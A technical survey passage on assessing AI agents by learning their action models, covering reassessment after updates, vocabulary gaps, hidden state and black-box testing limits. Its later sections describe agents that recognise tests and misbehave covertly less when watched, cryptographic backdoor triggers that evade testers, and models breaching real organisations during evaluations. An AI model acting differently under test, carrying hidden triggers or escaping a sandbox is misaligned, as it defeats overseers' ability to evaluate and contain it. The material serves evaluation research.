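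This test detects successes that happen for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot always loads the nearest package, whatever the instruction. It will pass every test in which the requested package is the nearest, but fail when another package is moved closer.

The account also requires the evaluator to set aside the runs in which the system didn't try. Suppose a robot that runs on a language model is told 100 times to load a package, and it tries 80 times and succeeds 76 times. Its success rate is 95% when it tries, but only 76% across all the instructions. The owner should plan around the 76%. Someone worried about misuse should pay more attention to the 95%, because a different instruction might get the robot to try in the other 20 cases.

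### Keeping every condition that might matter

The user may not have enough evidence to know whether the robot would succeed at an action. Research on safe action-model learning addresses this by permitting an action only where the evidence guarantees its result.

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, the 2017 paper by Stern and Juba, is for situations where a failed attempt would be too costly. Its example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The learner can't experiment, so it works only from recordings of successful plans:

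1. Assume that each action requires every possible condition and has no effects.
2. For every recorded success, remove the conditions that didn't hold beforehand.
3. Add everything that changed to the action's effects.

In symbols, let s be the state before a recorded success of action a, and s′ the state after it. Over all such recordings:

    ∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s
    ⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The true precondition can't include any fact that was ever missing before the action ran, and the true effect must include every fact that ever changed when it ran. The learner chooses the largest precondition and the smallest effect that fit the observations.

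Choosing the smallest effect is safe, even though the learner could miss something that the action does. Suppose loading a package also switches on the truck's warning lights, but the lights were already on in every recording. The learner doesn't list this effect, but it keeps "the lights are on" as a precondition, so its prediction is correct wherever its model permits loading. Stern and Juba prove that the predictions are correct for every action the model permits, so any plan made with the model will succeed.

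The drawback is that the model rules out some plans that would also have worked. In one example, a single recording shows a truck driving from A to B and picking up a package there. The model learned from it allows the drive from A to B only if the package is at B. A second recording, with the package somewhere else, removes this condition.

Stern and Juba also calculate how many recordings are enough to solve most new problems. Their example has one truck, one package and three locations, with 12 actions and only 12 possible states. Their formula gives about 3,600 recordings for solving 90% of problems with 95% confidence. That is enough for any distribution of problems, and the learner will usually need far fewer.

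The method needs many recordings partly because it learns about each combination of objects separately. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, instead learn one description for each type of action, as the assessor does with load_truck, so the number of recordings doesn't depend on how many trucks or packages there are. In tests on twelve planning domains, their method found the true model from at most two recordings each. They also prove that no other model that is provably safe given the recordings permits more plans. Like the basic assessor, their method assumes determinism, full observability and preconditions that are plain lists.

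### The two standards applied to one truck

Suppose a company has recordings of the delivery robot loading groceries but never pesticide. In every recording, the truck and the package were at the same location and the package wasn't yet in the truck. The cautious model of load_truck therefore has two real preconditions (the truck is at the location and the package is at the location) and two unnecessary ones (the package is not in the truck and the package is not toxic).

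| Request | Would the robot succeed if it tried? | Does the cautious model permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Load groceries, truck at the same location | Yes | Yes |
| Load pesticide, truck at the same location | Yes | No |
| Load groceries, truck elsewhere | No | No |

Under the first standard, the robot has the pesticide capability whether or not anyone has checked, but under the second, the company shouldn't rely on it yet. An assessor with a simulator can resolve this difference with one query, while a company that has only recordings has to wait until somebody loads pesticide.

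A cautious model is safe for planning deliveries but a bad choice for a hazard search. In the model, the robot can't load pesticide at all, so the planner would find no way to put pesticide and groceries in the same truck. The owner would conclude that the hazard is impossible, when the real robot can create it in two steps.

The hazard search needs a complete model, which never misses a plan that exists, although some of its plans will fail. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes how to learn both a complete model and a sound one, whose plans always work. With enough demonstrations, the two models become identical.

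A user left with several candidate models after an assessment can use them in the same way. When planning a delivery, the user can permit an instruction only where all the candidates permit it and predict the same result. When searching for hazards, the user can permit it wherever at least one candidate does, and consider every result the candidates predict.

The permissive search will produce false alarms. Recordings of successful grocery deliveries alone don't show that the truck has to be at the package's location, so the planner might produce a plan in which a truck in one town picks up pesticide in another. The owner can try that plan in the simulator. When the robot fails, the failure helps correct the complete model, which can use unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones.

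## Reassessing an agent after it changes

A learned model describes the agent as it was when the assessor queried it. The agent can change afterward, because developers send out updates, some robots keep learning from their owners, and parts wear out. Nayyar and colleagues also mention users who give the agent a different job. The owner may not be notified of these changes, and the old model still looks complete.

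Physical damage is a special problem because the assessor works in a simulator. If a robot's gripper wears out but the simulated gripper doesn't, every query will confirm the old model, so someone has to update the simulator before the robot is reassessed.

Nayyar and colleagues argue that relearning the whole model from scratch is often wasteful, since an update usually changes only part of what an agent does. Their method, Differential Assessment of AI Systems (DAAISy), starts from the old model and a short recording of the changed agent's behavior. It finds parts of the model that the recording contradicts and poses queries only about those. The agent must still be deterministic and fully observable, and it must not change during the assessment.

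### A rover that stops taking samples

Nayyar and colleagues' planetary rover has an instruction called sample_rock. In their formal description, the battery level is given by three separate statements (full, half and reserve), and the update changes sample_rock like this:

| | Old model | Updated rover |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Equipped for rock analysis, at the waypoint, battery half | Equipped for rock analysis, at the waypoint, battery full |
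| Effect | Sample taken, storage full, battery goes from half to reserve | Sample taken, storage full, battery goes from full to half |

The assessor, which has only the old model, asks the updated rover to take a sample with a half-full battery:

- s_I = {equipped_rock_analysis(rover1), battery_half(rover1), at(rover1, waypoint1)}
- π = sample_rock(rover1, storage1, waypoint1)
- answer = ⟨0, s_I⟩

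The old model predicted one completed step, so its precondition is wrong. Since every condition it lists was met, the updated rover must require at least one more.

The answer doesn't identify that condition, because any of the seven predicates in the two descriptions could explain the failure. The rover may need a full battery to take a sample, but it may also need its storage to be full, or need to not be at the waypoint. A person would dismiss the last two possibilities, but the assessor lacks the common sense to do so. With three options per predicate, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible preconditions, and the failure rules out only the 128 that this starting state satisfies.

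This one answer also gives no information about effects, because the rover didn't do anything. The update changed five slots of sample_rock, two in the precondition and three in the effect, and the answer doesn't determine any of them.

### What a recording adds

A recorded success is more useful. The assessor checks whether each predicate was true before and after the action, and works out which descriptions of the action fit. For example, if a predicate went from false to true, the action must make it true and can't require it to be true beforehand. The assessor then compares these descriptions with the old model.

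Suppose the recording shows the updated rover taking one sample with a full battery:

| Statement | Before → after | In the old model | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped for rock analysis | True → true | Required | Yes |
| At the waypoint | True → true | Required | Yes |
| Sample taken | False → true | Made true | Yes |
| Storage full | False → true | Made true | Yes |
| Battery full | True → false | Not mentioned | No |
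| Battery half | False → true | Required, then made false | No |
| Battery reserve | False → false | Made true | No |

The assessor keeps the old entries for the first four statements and reopens the six slots for the battery. The recording already settles two of these, since sampling must make "full" false and "half" true. Twelve combinations remain for the other four slots.

The failed query now helps more than it did alone. It eliminates three of the twelve, and each of the other nine requires that the battery be full, that it not be half full, or both. One more query, with the battery at reserve, also fails and leaves seven. If the battery always has exactly one of the three levels, these seven are functionally equivalent, and all mean that the rover needs a full battery.

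DAAISy forms its queries in much the same way. If an instruction appears in the recording, DAAISy takes the state from before the action, removes the statement in question and asks the agent to try again. If the statement was already false, removing it changes nothing under the closed-world assumption, so an implementation has to make it true instead. For instructions that don't appear in the recording, DAAISy uses a planner to look for distinguishing queries, as it does when it learns from scratch.

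### Finding what the agent can no longer do

Recordings of an agent's successful actions are better at revealing new abilities than lost ones, because an agent that has lost an ability stops using it. Srivastava and Verma illustrate this with a robot that travels between a lab, a factory and a warehouse. If the old model has no direct move from the lab to the warehouse and the robot makes one, the robot has clearly gained an ability. If the old model allows the direct move but the robot goes via the factory, it may have lost the direct move or may just have taken a detour.

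To rule out detours, Nayyar and colleagues put the agent in a mode where it always takes as few steps as possible. The assessor then uses the old model to compute the shortest plan between the agent's starting and final states. If that plan is shorter than the agent's, some instruction in it must no longer work. The assessor finds the first instruction at which the two plans differ and reopens all of that instruction's slots.

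This last step seems to have a gap. Nayyar and colleagues argue that the first differing instruction must have changed, but the changed instruction can come later in the plan. Suppose a robot used to reach the warehouse by driving to a dock and taking a ferry, and the update disabled the ferry instruction. The robot now starts by taking a lift to a bridge and needs three steps instead of two. The plans differ at the first step, so the assessor re-examines the drive instruction, which still works, and misses the disabled ferry instruction.

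The method also requires the agent to have a mode in which it finds shortest plans. A conventional planner can be set to do this, but there is usually no guarantee that a robot running on a trained neural network will.

### How many queries it saved

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning competition domains. For each domain, they used the published version as the changed agent and made six versions of the old model by randomly altering some of the slots in a copy. They also gave the assessor one recording of ten actions from a shortest solution to a random problem.

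This table gives the average number of queries when half of the slots were wrong. The third column is the number that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, starting from scratch, needed to reach the same accuracy. (The slot counts are lower than in the earlier experiments, probably because object types rule out many of the combinations.)

| Domain | Slots | Queries from scratch | Queries with DAAISy |
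|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 36 | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 50 | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 134 | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy used between a fifth and a little under half as many queries as the older algorithm, and it needed fewer when less of the model had changed. But it often missed some changes, whereas the older algorithm gets every slot right if it runs to the end.

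For Gripper and Blocksworld, DAAISy's models were nearly correct when up to 40% of the slots had changed. With more than half changed, at least 70% of the slots were right in five of the six domains. With every slot changed, at least 50% were right in all six. These percentages overstate how much DAAISy repaired, because they include slots the old model already had right. If half of the old model's slots are wrong, it starts at 50% accuracy, and reaching 70% means repairing only two in five of the errors.

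Random alterations may also imitate real updates poorly. A new battery policy would probably affect several related slots at once, as in the rover example, and leave most instructions unchanged. Such changes could be easier to find if the recording includes an affected instruction, and harder if it doesn't.

### Changes that the recording does not touch

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the updated model agrees with every recorded action and every answer. It can still be wrong about anything else, because the assessor never questions a slot that the recording gives it no reason to doubt. For the rover, it could miss these changes:

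- The rover no longer needs its rock-analysis equipment, but it was carrying the equipment in the recording.
- It now takes samples only in daylight, and the recording dates from daytime.
- Sampling now switches on a lamp, which was already on.
- The instruction for taking pictures has changed, but the rover took no pictures.

Nayyar and colleagues point out that some finite set of observations would reveal every change. However, the owner cannot tell from the finished model whether the recording contained such a set.

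Nayyar and colleagues suggest adding new instructions to the old model with empty preconditions and effects. If the recording doesn't include a new instruction, nothing contradicts its empty description, and the user will read that the rover can always carry it out and that doing so has no effect. It is safer to mark all the new instruction's slots as undecided, so that the assessor has to investigate them.

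The vocabulary also has to stay the same. If an update makes the rover sensitive to dust and the user has no word for dust, the method can't express what has changed. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) describes a program that can invent new predicates while it repairs its rules. In one run in MiniHack, a set of small game worlds, its rules stabilized by step 20 and its prediction error fell to zero. But an invented predicate might mean nothing to the user, who would then have to work out what it stands for.

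### When the outcomes are random

If an agent's actions have random outcomes, an update can change the probabilities of those outcomes without changing any precondition or effect. For example, a café robot with a worn gripper can still pick up cans, but it succeeds less often.

*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) deals with both kinds of change. Its method, Continual Learning and Planning (CLaP), builds on QACE. The same program learns the model and uses it to carry out a series of tasks in a world that may change at any time. It checks the result of each step in two ways.

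CLaP first checks whether the model allows the result. If the robot picks up a can while its battery is empty, the model's precondition is wrong, so CLaP reopens the slots involved and queries only those. It can do this even if the agent changes while CLaP is still learning.

If the result is possible, CLaP checks whether the outcomes still occur about as often as they should. It uses Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the observed number of each outcome with the expected number:

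    χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With the old probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the café robot should pick up the item in 84 of 120 attempts, lose its charge in 24 and do nothing in 12. Suppose the real numbers are 72, 30 and 18. Then χ² = 144/84 + 36/24 + 36/12 ≈ 6.2. For three outcomes, a value this high would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is just below CLaP's threshold of 5%, so the program discards the old probabilities and estimates new ones. (The paper specifies the test with "0 degrees of freedom", which looks like a slip. With three outcomes there are two.)

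CLaP runs this test only after more than 100 results for an instruction. A café robot that picks up 20 items a day would work for over five days before the test could detect the change. CLaP also repeats the test after every further result, so over a long period it will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

Karia and colleagues checked the test with two levers that led to a goal 80% and 20% of the time at first, and 10% and 90% of the time later. CLaP switched levers and reached the goal about 1,550 times in 2,000 steps. A version of QACE that relearns its model only after a result that is impossible under that model never detected the change and reached the goal about 950 times.

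The main experiments used four planning domains, with five tasks in each and 100,000 simulator steps per task. Between tasks, the researchers altered the preconditions or effects of one randomly chosen action. CLaP completed many more tasks than the adapted QACE in three of the domains. In the elevator domain, QACE used up its steps relearning actions irrelevant to the task and did worse than even Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that builds no model. CLaP had little advantage in the fourth domain, Tireworld, which has only two actions and is therefore easy to relearn completely.

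CLaP saves effort by repairing only the parts of the model that get in the way of the current task, so the model's description of an action that the task doesn't need can stay wrong indefinitely. This is fine for a robot that only has to finish its deliveries, but an owner who searches the model for hazards needs those descriptions to be right as well.

There seems to be no direct successor that applies CLaP to outside assessment. PCML, the more recent method from Bramblett and colleagues, keeps all its observations, so anyone who reuses it after the agent is updated should first set aside the old ones.

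### When to reassess

The clearest trigger for reassessment is a known change, such as a software update, retraining, a replaced part, or a move to a new site. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about an AI system often goes out of date suddenly, which makes these events better triggers than scheduled dates. Reassessment should ideally come before the new version goes into use. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) studies a system for robots that checks each new version of a capability before activating it and can return to the previous one.

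A robot that learns all the time has no distinct update to prompt a reassessment. For such systems, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and periodic re-testing.

The second trigger is a result that the model doesn't predict. For a deterministic agent, one such result is enough, unless it comes from a sensor error. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes a program that relearns when the same rule fails twice in a row. This filters out isolated errors, but it wouldn't work for the café robot if the rule predicts only the most likely outcome. Pick-item fails 30% of the time, so two attempts in a row have a 9% chance of both failing even if nothing has changed. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) offers a better method for random behaviour, which is to run the unchanged system twice, measure how much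 the two runs differ, and count a new version as changed only if it differs by more than that.

An owner can also keep a small set of queries to repeat after every update, with one that succeeded for each instruction and one that failed for each of its preconditions. For load_truck, that is three queries. Repeating the set would have revealed the change to the rover at once, because the query that had succeeded with a half-full battery would now fail. It would also have revealed that the rover no longer needs its equipment, which the recording did not show. Until the reassessment is finished, the owner should use only instructions that have passed. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar policy for a decision-making agent, which stays pessimistic after a change except where it has updated knowledge.

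Nayyar and colleagues leave open how much an agent has to change before learning from scratch is better. The answer depends largely on how long a query takes. Most of the domains in the original experiments needed at most 25 milliseconds per query, so the 255 queries that DAAISy saved on Rovers would have taken about six seconds, which is too little to justify accepting a partly wrong model. With a detailed physics simulator that needs a minute per query, learning from scratch would take more than five hours and DAAISy about one.

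Even with a slow simulator, the assessor should start from scratch if the user needs new words in the vocabulary, nobody trusts the old model, the repeated queries fail for many unrelated instructions, or the owner will use the new model to rule out hazards. Differential assessment is most useful when queries are slow, the update is small, and the recording includes every instruction that the update could have affected.

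## When the method gives wrong or incomplete models

A model can be wrong even if nobody has modified the agent since the assessment. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the vocabulary, the form of the model, the simulator, and how the agent behaves outside the simulator. When the vocabulary or the form is inadequate, the agent's answers often contradict each other, so the user can see that something is wrong. The answers usually stay consistent when the simulator is faulty or when only rare conditions trigger a behavior, so the user gets no such warning.

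### A concept that the vocabulary lacks

Suppose load_truck also requires a charged battery, and the vocabulary has no word for the battery. It does have a word for brown packages, although colour makes no difference to this robot. The assessor wants to know whether a package has to be brown. The truck and the package are at l1 in all three of its queries:

| Query | In the simulator | In the vocabulary | Result | Version the assessor discards |
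|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown package, battery charged | Brown | Robot loads it | The package must not be brown |
| 2 | White package, battery flat | Not brown | Robot fails | Colour doesn't matter |
| 3 | White package, battery charged | Not brown | Robot loads it | The package must be brown |

After Query 2, the assessor attributes the failure to the colour because nothing else in its vocabulary has changed since Query 1. Query 3 starts from a state that looks identical to the one in Query 2, but this time the robot succeeds. The assessor has now discarded all three versions. In theory, at least one of them always agrees with the agent, provided that the vocabulary can express the agent's true model.

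In practice, the assessor may not detect the contradiction. The 2021 implementation stores each answer, so it would treat Query 3 as a repeat of Query 2, reuse the failure, and return a model in which packages must be brown. If Query 3 had come first, it would have stored the success and correctly inferred that colour doesn't matter. An easy check is therefore to run the assessment twice, with the saved states in a different order each time, because a difference between the two models means that something is missing.

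If the battery happens to be charged in every saved state, no contradiction appears. The assessor then learns the load_truck model from the earlier example, and the user finds out about the battery when the robot fails at work. If the battery is flat in some test states, an assessor that allows for random outcomes would treat the share of those states as part of the robot's failure rate.

A step in a proof in the capability paper by Verma and colleagues can also serve as a test for missing concepts. They suppose that their algorithm has added a precondition that was false in a recording where the capability worked. The agent would then need the condition only sometimes, which they conclude can't happen if the vocabulary can express the capability. Without that assumption it can happen, so an assessor should compare its finished model with every recorded success. If the model rules out any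 of them, the vocabulary or the form of the model is inadequate.

The simulator still has the missing information, so the assessor can search for it. The full simulator states behind Queries 2 and 3 may differ in hundreds of numbers. The assessor can copy half of the differing numbers from the working state into the failing one and run the query again. If the robot now loads the package, the cause is in that half. If a single number is responsible, repeated halving finds it among 200 candidates in eight runs. About seven more runs would find the charge level, to the nearest percent, at which loading starts to work. The search is harder if several numbers matter together, and it fails if the simulator rejects the mixed states.

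Someone still has to turn the result into a concept the user understands, such as "the battery is above 15%". Verma and colleagues point to research on eliciting concepts from users, and to tutoring systems that teach people a fixed vocabulary. A capability model doesn't need such a concept for details the agent can change itself, such as which way Link faces.

A concept can also be present but badly defined. In a simulated world of blocks, Verma and colleagues define "a is on b" as true when the two blocks have the same horizontal position and a is higher. They note that such definitions can be inaccurate. This one is also true when a third block sits between a and b, so an instruction to lift a directly off b would work in only some of the states where "a is on b" is true. The answers look the same as when a concept is missing, but the remedy is to correct the definition.

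### State that the simulator does not report

The cargo door lock from the first section produces the same contradiction as the battery, but the assessor can't find the cause by comparing the full simulator states because they don't include the lock.

Hidden state also makes it harder to set up a query. The assessor restores only the part of a saved state that the simulator reports, so the lock may stay as the previous query left it. If the door locks automatically whenever the truck drives, a loading query will fail after a driving query but succeed after a restart, so the answers depend on the order of the queries.

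The best solution is for the developer to make the simulator report the lock. If that isn't possible, the assessor has three weaker options:

- It can restart the simulator before every query. This makes the answers consistent, but the model then describes the robot only for the lock's starting position.
- It can begin every query with steps that put the lock in a known position, if the robot has an instruction for unlocking the door.
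- It can add a predicate about the past, such as "the truck has driven since the door was last open", and work out its value from its own record of the query.

The capability paper leaves partially observable settings to future work. Verma and colleagues (2021) cite an older method by Amir and Chang that learns models of partially observable worlds, but from recordings rather than from queries it chooses.

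Contradictory answers can have other causes too. Rerunning queries with the store of earlier answers turned off helps to tell them apart:

| Cause | Same query from the same saved simulator state | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Same answer every time | Another simulator state with the same description |
| Hidden state | Same answer after each restart, but not always without one | The queries that came before |
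| Random outcomes | Different answers, even after a restart | Chance |
| Change in the agent | Same answer now, but not the one on record | The date of the query |

This table can be misleading for two reasons. Many simulators restart with the same random seed, which makes random outcomes look deterministic, so the assessor should vary the seed. And if the agent's memory survives a restart, the effect of that memory can look like a change in the agent.

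### Conditions that do not fit on a plain list

The earlier checklist mentioned a robot that can load a truck with either a forklift or a crane. Its true precondition contains an "or":

```
(and (at ?t ?l) (at ?p ?l)
     (or (forklift ?l) (crane ?l)))
```

The basic assessor can only learn a list of conditions that must all hold. It starts from a state where loading works and changes one statement at a time, so what it learns about the equipment depends on which working state it found:

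| Equipment in the working state | What the assessor sees | Learned condition | Error in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Loading works without the forklift, and also without the crane | None | Allows loading at a site with neither |
| Forklift only | Loading fails without the forklift and still works with a crane added | Forklift | Forbids loading at a site with only a crane |
| Crane only | Loading fails without the crane and still works with a forklift added | Crane | Forbids loading at a site with only a forklift |

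In each row, the learned condition fits everything the assessor saw, so none of these errors produces a contradiction on its own. An owner who plans deliveries with the first model will eventually send the robot somewhere it can't load. The other two models are worse for a hazard search, because they leave out things the robot can do.

The assessor can test for this. If an instruction worked in two states, every condition on a plain list must hold in both, so the instruction must also work in any state that keeps everything the two have in common. For example, suppose the robot succeeds at a site with only a forklift and at a site with only a crane, both with the truck and the package in place. It fails at a third site that has the truck and the package in place but no lifting equipment. No plain list fits all three results. Passing many such tests makes the assumption more plausible but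 can't prove it.

The user can fix the problem by adding a predicate for "lifting equipment is available" or by treating forklift loading and crane loading as separate instructions. The method of Bramblett and colleagues allows "or" in its conditions, but it needs more observations.

The learned model can't express some conditions even when the vocabulary has all the necessary words. Suppose the robot refuses to load food into a truck that already contains pesticide. The vocabulary includes "toxic" and "in", but load_truck takes only one package, one truck and one location as parameters. The rule concerns a second package, so the model can't refer to it. Adding a predicate about the truck itself, such as contaminated(?t), with a test that checks everything inside the truck, solves the problem.

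Effects can also be conditional. If the robot drops each package when it unloads, fragile packages break and sturdy ones don't. Seeing one of each rules out both that unloading always makes "broken" true and that unloading always leaves "broken" unchanged, so again no version is left. PDDL can express "when the package is fragile, it breaks", and the assessor uses such conditional effects in its own planning problems to find queries, but the models it learns can't contain them. The user can get around this by splitting the instruction into unload_fragile and unload_sturdy.

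### Errors in the simulator

If the simulator is wrong, the assessor can learn a model that matches the simulation perfectly but misdescribes how the agent behaves in the real world. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this in the ethics statement of their 2021 paper, where they describe the learned model as correct "as per the simulations".

Suppose the real robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, but the simulated arm can lift anything. Even if the vocabulary has a word for heavy packages, the assessor will find that weight doesn't matter, and every further query in the simulator will confirm this. A simulator can also understate what the robot can do. If the simulated robot is slightly too wide for a doorway that the real one fits through, the model will rule out the robot doing anything in the room beyond. A hazard search would then report that the robot can't cause harm there.

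Verma and colleagues suggest that research on formally verifying simulators could help. Verification can show that a simulator follows its specification, but the specification may contain the wrong weight limit, so someone also has to compare the simulator with the real robot.

In their 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues write that their probabilistic method can also work without a simulator when safety isn't critical. They leave open how to determine when it is safe to query an agent in the real world. This is difficult because the assessor learns preconditions by violating them. Asking a real robot to load a package from an empty bay is harmless, but testing whether it stops at the top of a staircase would be reckless.

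Records of ordinary work are a safer source of evidence. For each logged delivery, the owner can set the simulator to the recorded starting state, run the same instructions and compare the result with the log. If 29 randomly chosen deliveries all match, the owner can be 95% confident that the simulator gets fewer than 10% of such deliveries wrong. But operators usually avoid situations in which the robot would fail, so the logs contain little evidence about preconditions.

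### Rare triggers

Suppose an agent behaves unsafely on one query in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent queries all miss this behaviour is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the assessor needs about 30,000 queries. These take less than 13 minutes if each query takes 25 milliseconds, but about three weeks if each takes a minute.

The problem is much worse when the trigger is rare in tests but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a February 2026 preprint by Vishal Srivastava (not the Siddharth Srivastava of the assessment papers), studies this case. One example is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Srivastava writes ε for the share of test situations that contain the trigger, δ for its share in use, m for the number of tests, and L for the difference in average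 loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) between situations with and without the trigger.

His first result is for a passive evaluator, which draws its tests at random from a fixed collection. He compares a safe agent with one that differs from it only when the trigger is present. However the evaluator estimates the risk in use, its expected error for at least one of the two agents is no smaller than

    (δL / 4) (1 − ε)^m

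Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000, the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the owner drives only in snow, and the unsafe car always crashes in snow. The true crash rates of the two cars are then 0% and 100%, and the formula gives an expected error of at least 23 percentage points. The real minimum is probably about twice that, because whenever no test contains snow, the two cars produce identical results and the evaluator has to give them the same estimate, which is off by at least 50 points on average.

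The assessor in this account chooses its own queries, so Srivastava's second result, for adaptive evaluators, is more relevant. He scatters the triggers with a random function, which gives every new query the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier answers. The lower limit on the error is then

    (εL / 4) (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is only about 0.002 percentage points, because the unsafe agent fails only 0.01% of the time. Its scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing. The adaptive result therefore shows that even cleverly chosen queries can't reliably reveal whether a rare failure exists, but it doesn't show that an assessor can badly misjudge everyday risk.

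Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that an adaptive tester can't find but users encounter constantly. Each input includes a code, and the agent misbehaves if the code is valid. Whoever controls the agent's surroundings has a secret key for producing valid codes. Under standard assumptions, no efficient tester without the key can tell whether the agent is safe noticeably better than by guessing. This result matters for sabotage, but a delivery robot is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident. The result doesn't apply if the tester can compute the codes.

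Drawing test situations from the places where the agent will work is a simple remedy for the snow problem. If half of the owner's trips involve snow, the chance that ten test drives based on randomly chosen trips include no snow is only about 0.1%. Wu and colleagues show that a single set of tests can cover many places, as long as the places are similar enough. The number of tests then depends mainly on how different the places are and grows only logarithmically with the number of places. These tests give good estimates of average performance but can still miss a failure that is rare everywhere. For such failures, Srivastava recommends safeguards beyond black-box testing, such as limits built into the system, monitoring during use and methods for inspecting its internals.

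### Why these limits do not contradict the 2021 guarantees

The section on operating limits mentioned that, according to Wu and colleagues, black-box testing can't in general certify a claim about *every* case. Their paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, gives an exact limit. Suppose an agent's situation consists of n true-or-false statements, so there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and an evaluator wants to estimate the number in which the agent fails, to within M. For large enough n, no evaluator that makes T queries can do this with a success rate of two-thirds for all agents of a certain complexity if

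    T (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

With 20 statements, the right-hand side is 262,144. Even if an error of 50 in either direction is acceptable, about 2,600 queries are not enough. The proof compares an agent that never fails with one that fails in 2M + 1 consecutive situations, starting at a random point in the numbered list. The queries hit this stretch at most about a quarter of the time. The faulty agent can be simple. For example, a robot that misbehaves whenever its trip counter is between two particular numbers needs only two comparisons in its software.

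This doesn't contradict the 2021 guarantees because they assume the agent belongs to a known class in which every precondition is a plain list. Without that assumption, an instruction could work in any subset of the 1,048,576 situations, and there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 subsets. With the assumption, there are only 3²⁰ possible preconditions, or about 3.5 billion. Once the assessor has one state in which the instruction works, it can find the right list with 20 more queries by changing each statement in turn.

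The size of the class is only part of the explanation. It also matters whether a wrong model makes wrong predictions in the situations the assessor will test. Wu and colleagues mention a class of agents for which a few random tests are enough. Each agent looks at a fixed subset of the statements and fails when an odd number of them are true. With 20 statements there are about a million such agents, and all of them fail in exactly half of the situations, except the one that looks at no statements and never fails. Ten random tests will catch a faulty one 99.9% of the time. There are also about a million agents that fail in exactly one situation, and ten random tests will almost never catch one of those.

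Plain lists don't remove this difficulty entirely. If an instruction's precondition specifies all 20 statements, the instruction works in only one situation out of a million, so an assessor that tries random situations will probably never see it work. If no saved state satisfies the precondition either, the 2021 algorithm gets stuck, as it did with charge_truck.

Queries also can't prove that an agent belongs to the assumed class. Wu and colleagues point out that, without restrictions on the agent, any finite set of answers also fits another agent that behaves differently in every untested case. Evidence that the agent belongs to the class has to come from how it works. A developer can check whether a robot's preconditions are plain lists if it runs on a conventional planner, but not if it runs on a neural network. Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the assumptions behind a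 claim. For the delivery robot, the user should receive the model with a sentence such as "This assumes that every instruction has a fixed list of conditions."

### Agents that recognise a test

The method assumes that an agent behaves the same way in the simulator as outside it. This assumption fails if the agent can tell that it is in a simulator and behaves better there, because queries then never reveal unsafe behaviour that may be constant in use. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that language models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and that they misbehave covertly less often when they believe this.

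In planning terms, "this is a test" is a hidden statement that is true in every query. The assessor can't vary it, so the answers remain consistent and the model looks complete. The assessor's queries may also reveal that the agent is being tested. In the load_truck example, the assessor asked the robot to load a package that was both at the location and in the truck, which never happens in a real warehouse. A conventional planner would process this state like any other, but an agent built on a language model might recognise it as artificial.

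An assessor can make its queries harder to recognise as tests by starting from recorded working days and avoiding impossible states, but this rules out some of the most informative queries. The owner can also compare the model's predictions with what the agent does in actual use. A systematic difference could mean that the agent behaves differently when tested, but it could also come from an ordinary error in the simulator. To find out which, the owner can run the same task in the simulator with and without the details that reveal the test. If adding or removing those details changes the agent's behaviour, the agent is reacting to the test.

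### Simulators that are not closed

The method also assumes that the agent's actions during a query have no effects outside the simulator. The assessor deliberately puts the agent in situations where instructions may fail, and an owner looking for hazards will try to reproduce them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

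The delivery robot's simulator is closed if it can't send commands to the real motors. A simulator for an agent that uses software also needs to be cut off from outside networks, working passwords and real customer data. The people running the assessment can check this before the first query. For example, they can try to send a message from inside the simulator to an outside address they control, and they shouldn't start if it arrives.

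### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can break most of these assumptions at once. It accepts any instruction in ordinary language. Even a 100-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, most of them nonsense. Earlier messages and stored notes can affect the response, so the latest request isn't the whole state. The provider may also update the underlying model during the assessment.

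The lack of agreed predicates may be the hardest obstacle. A program can check whether a package is at a location from its coordinates, but there is no comparable test for "the reply is polite" or "the summary is accurate". If another language model judges 20 such statements about each state and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will describe the whole state correctly only 36% of the time. An assessor that discards a version after a single contradictory answer can't work with descriptions this unreliable.

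Recent work removes some of these obstacles. An assessor that asks the agent to reach a state doesn't need a list of instructions. Bramblett and colleagues have assessed agents built on foundation models this way, but only in small worlds with a fixed set of predicates. Lu and colleagues' method doesn't need predicates, but it doesn't identify which conditions a task depends on. None of these methods provides a vocabulary for open-ended text.

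For now, the most suitable language-model agents are those that do a narrow job through software with clear records. For an agent that books flights, for example, the state is the contents of the booking database, and a simple database lookup can check a predicate such as "customer c has a seat on flight f". A copy of the booking system with invented customers can serve as the simulator. The assessor can word the instruction "book flight f for customer c" the same way every time, start a new conversation for every query, and repeat each query to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

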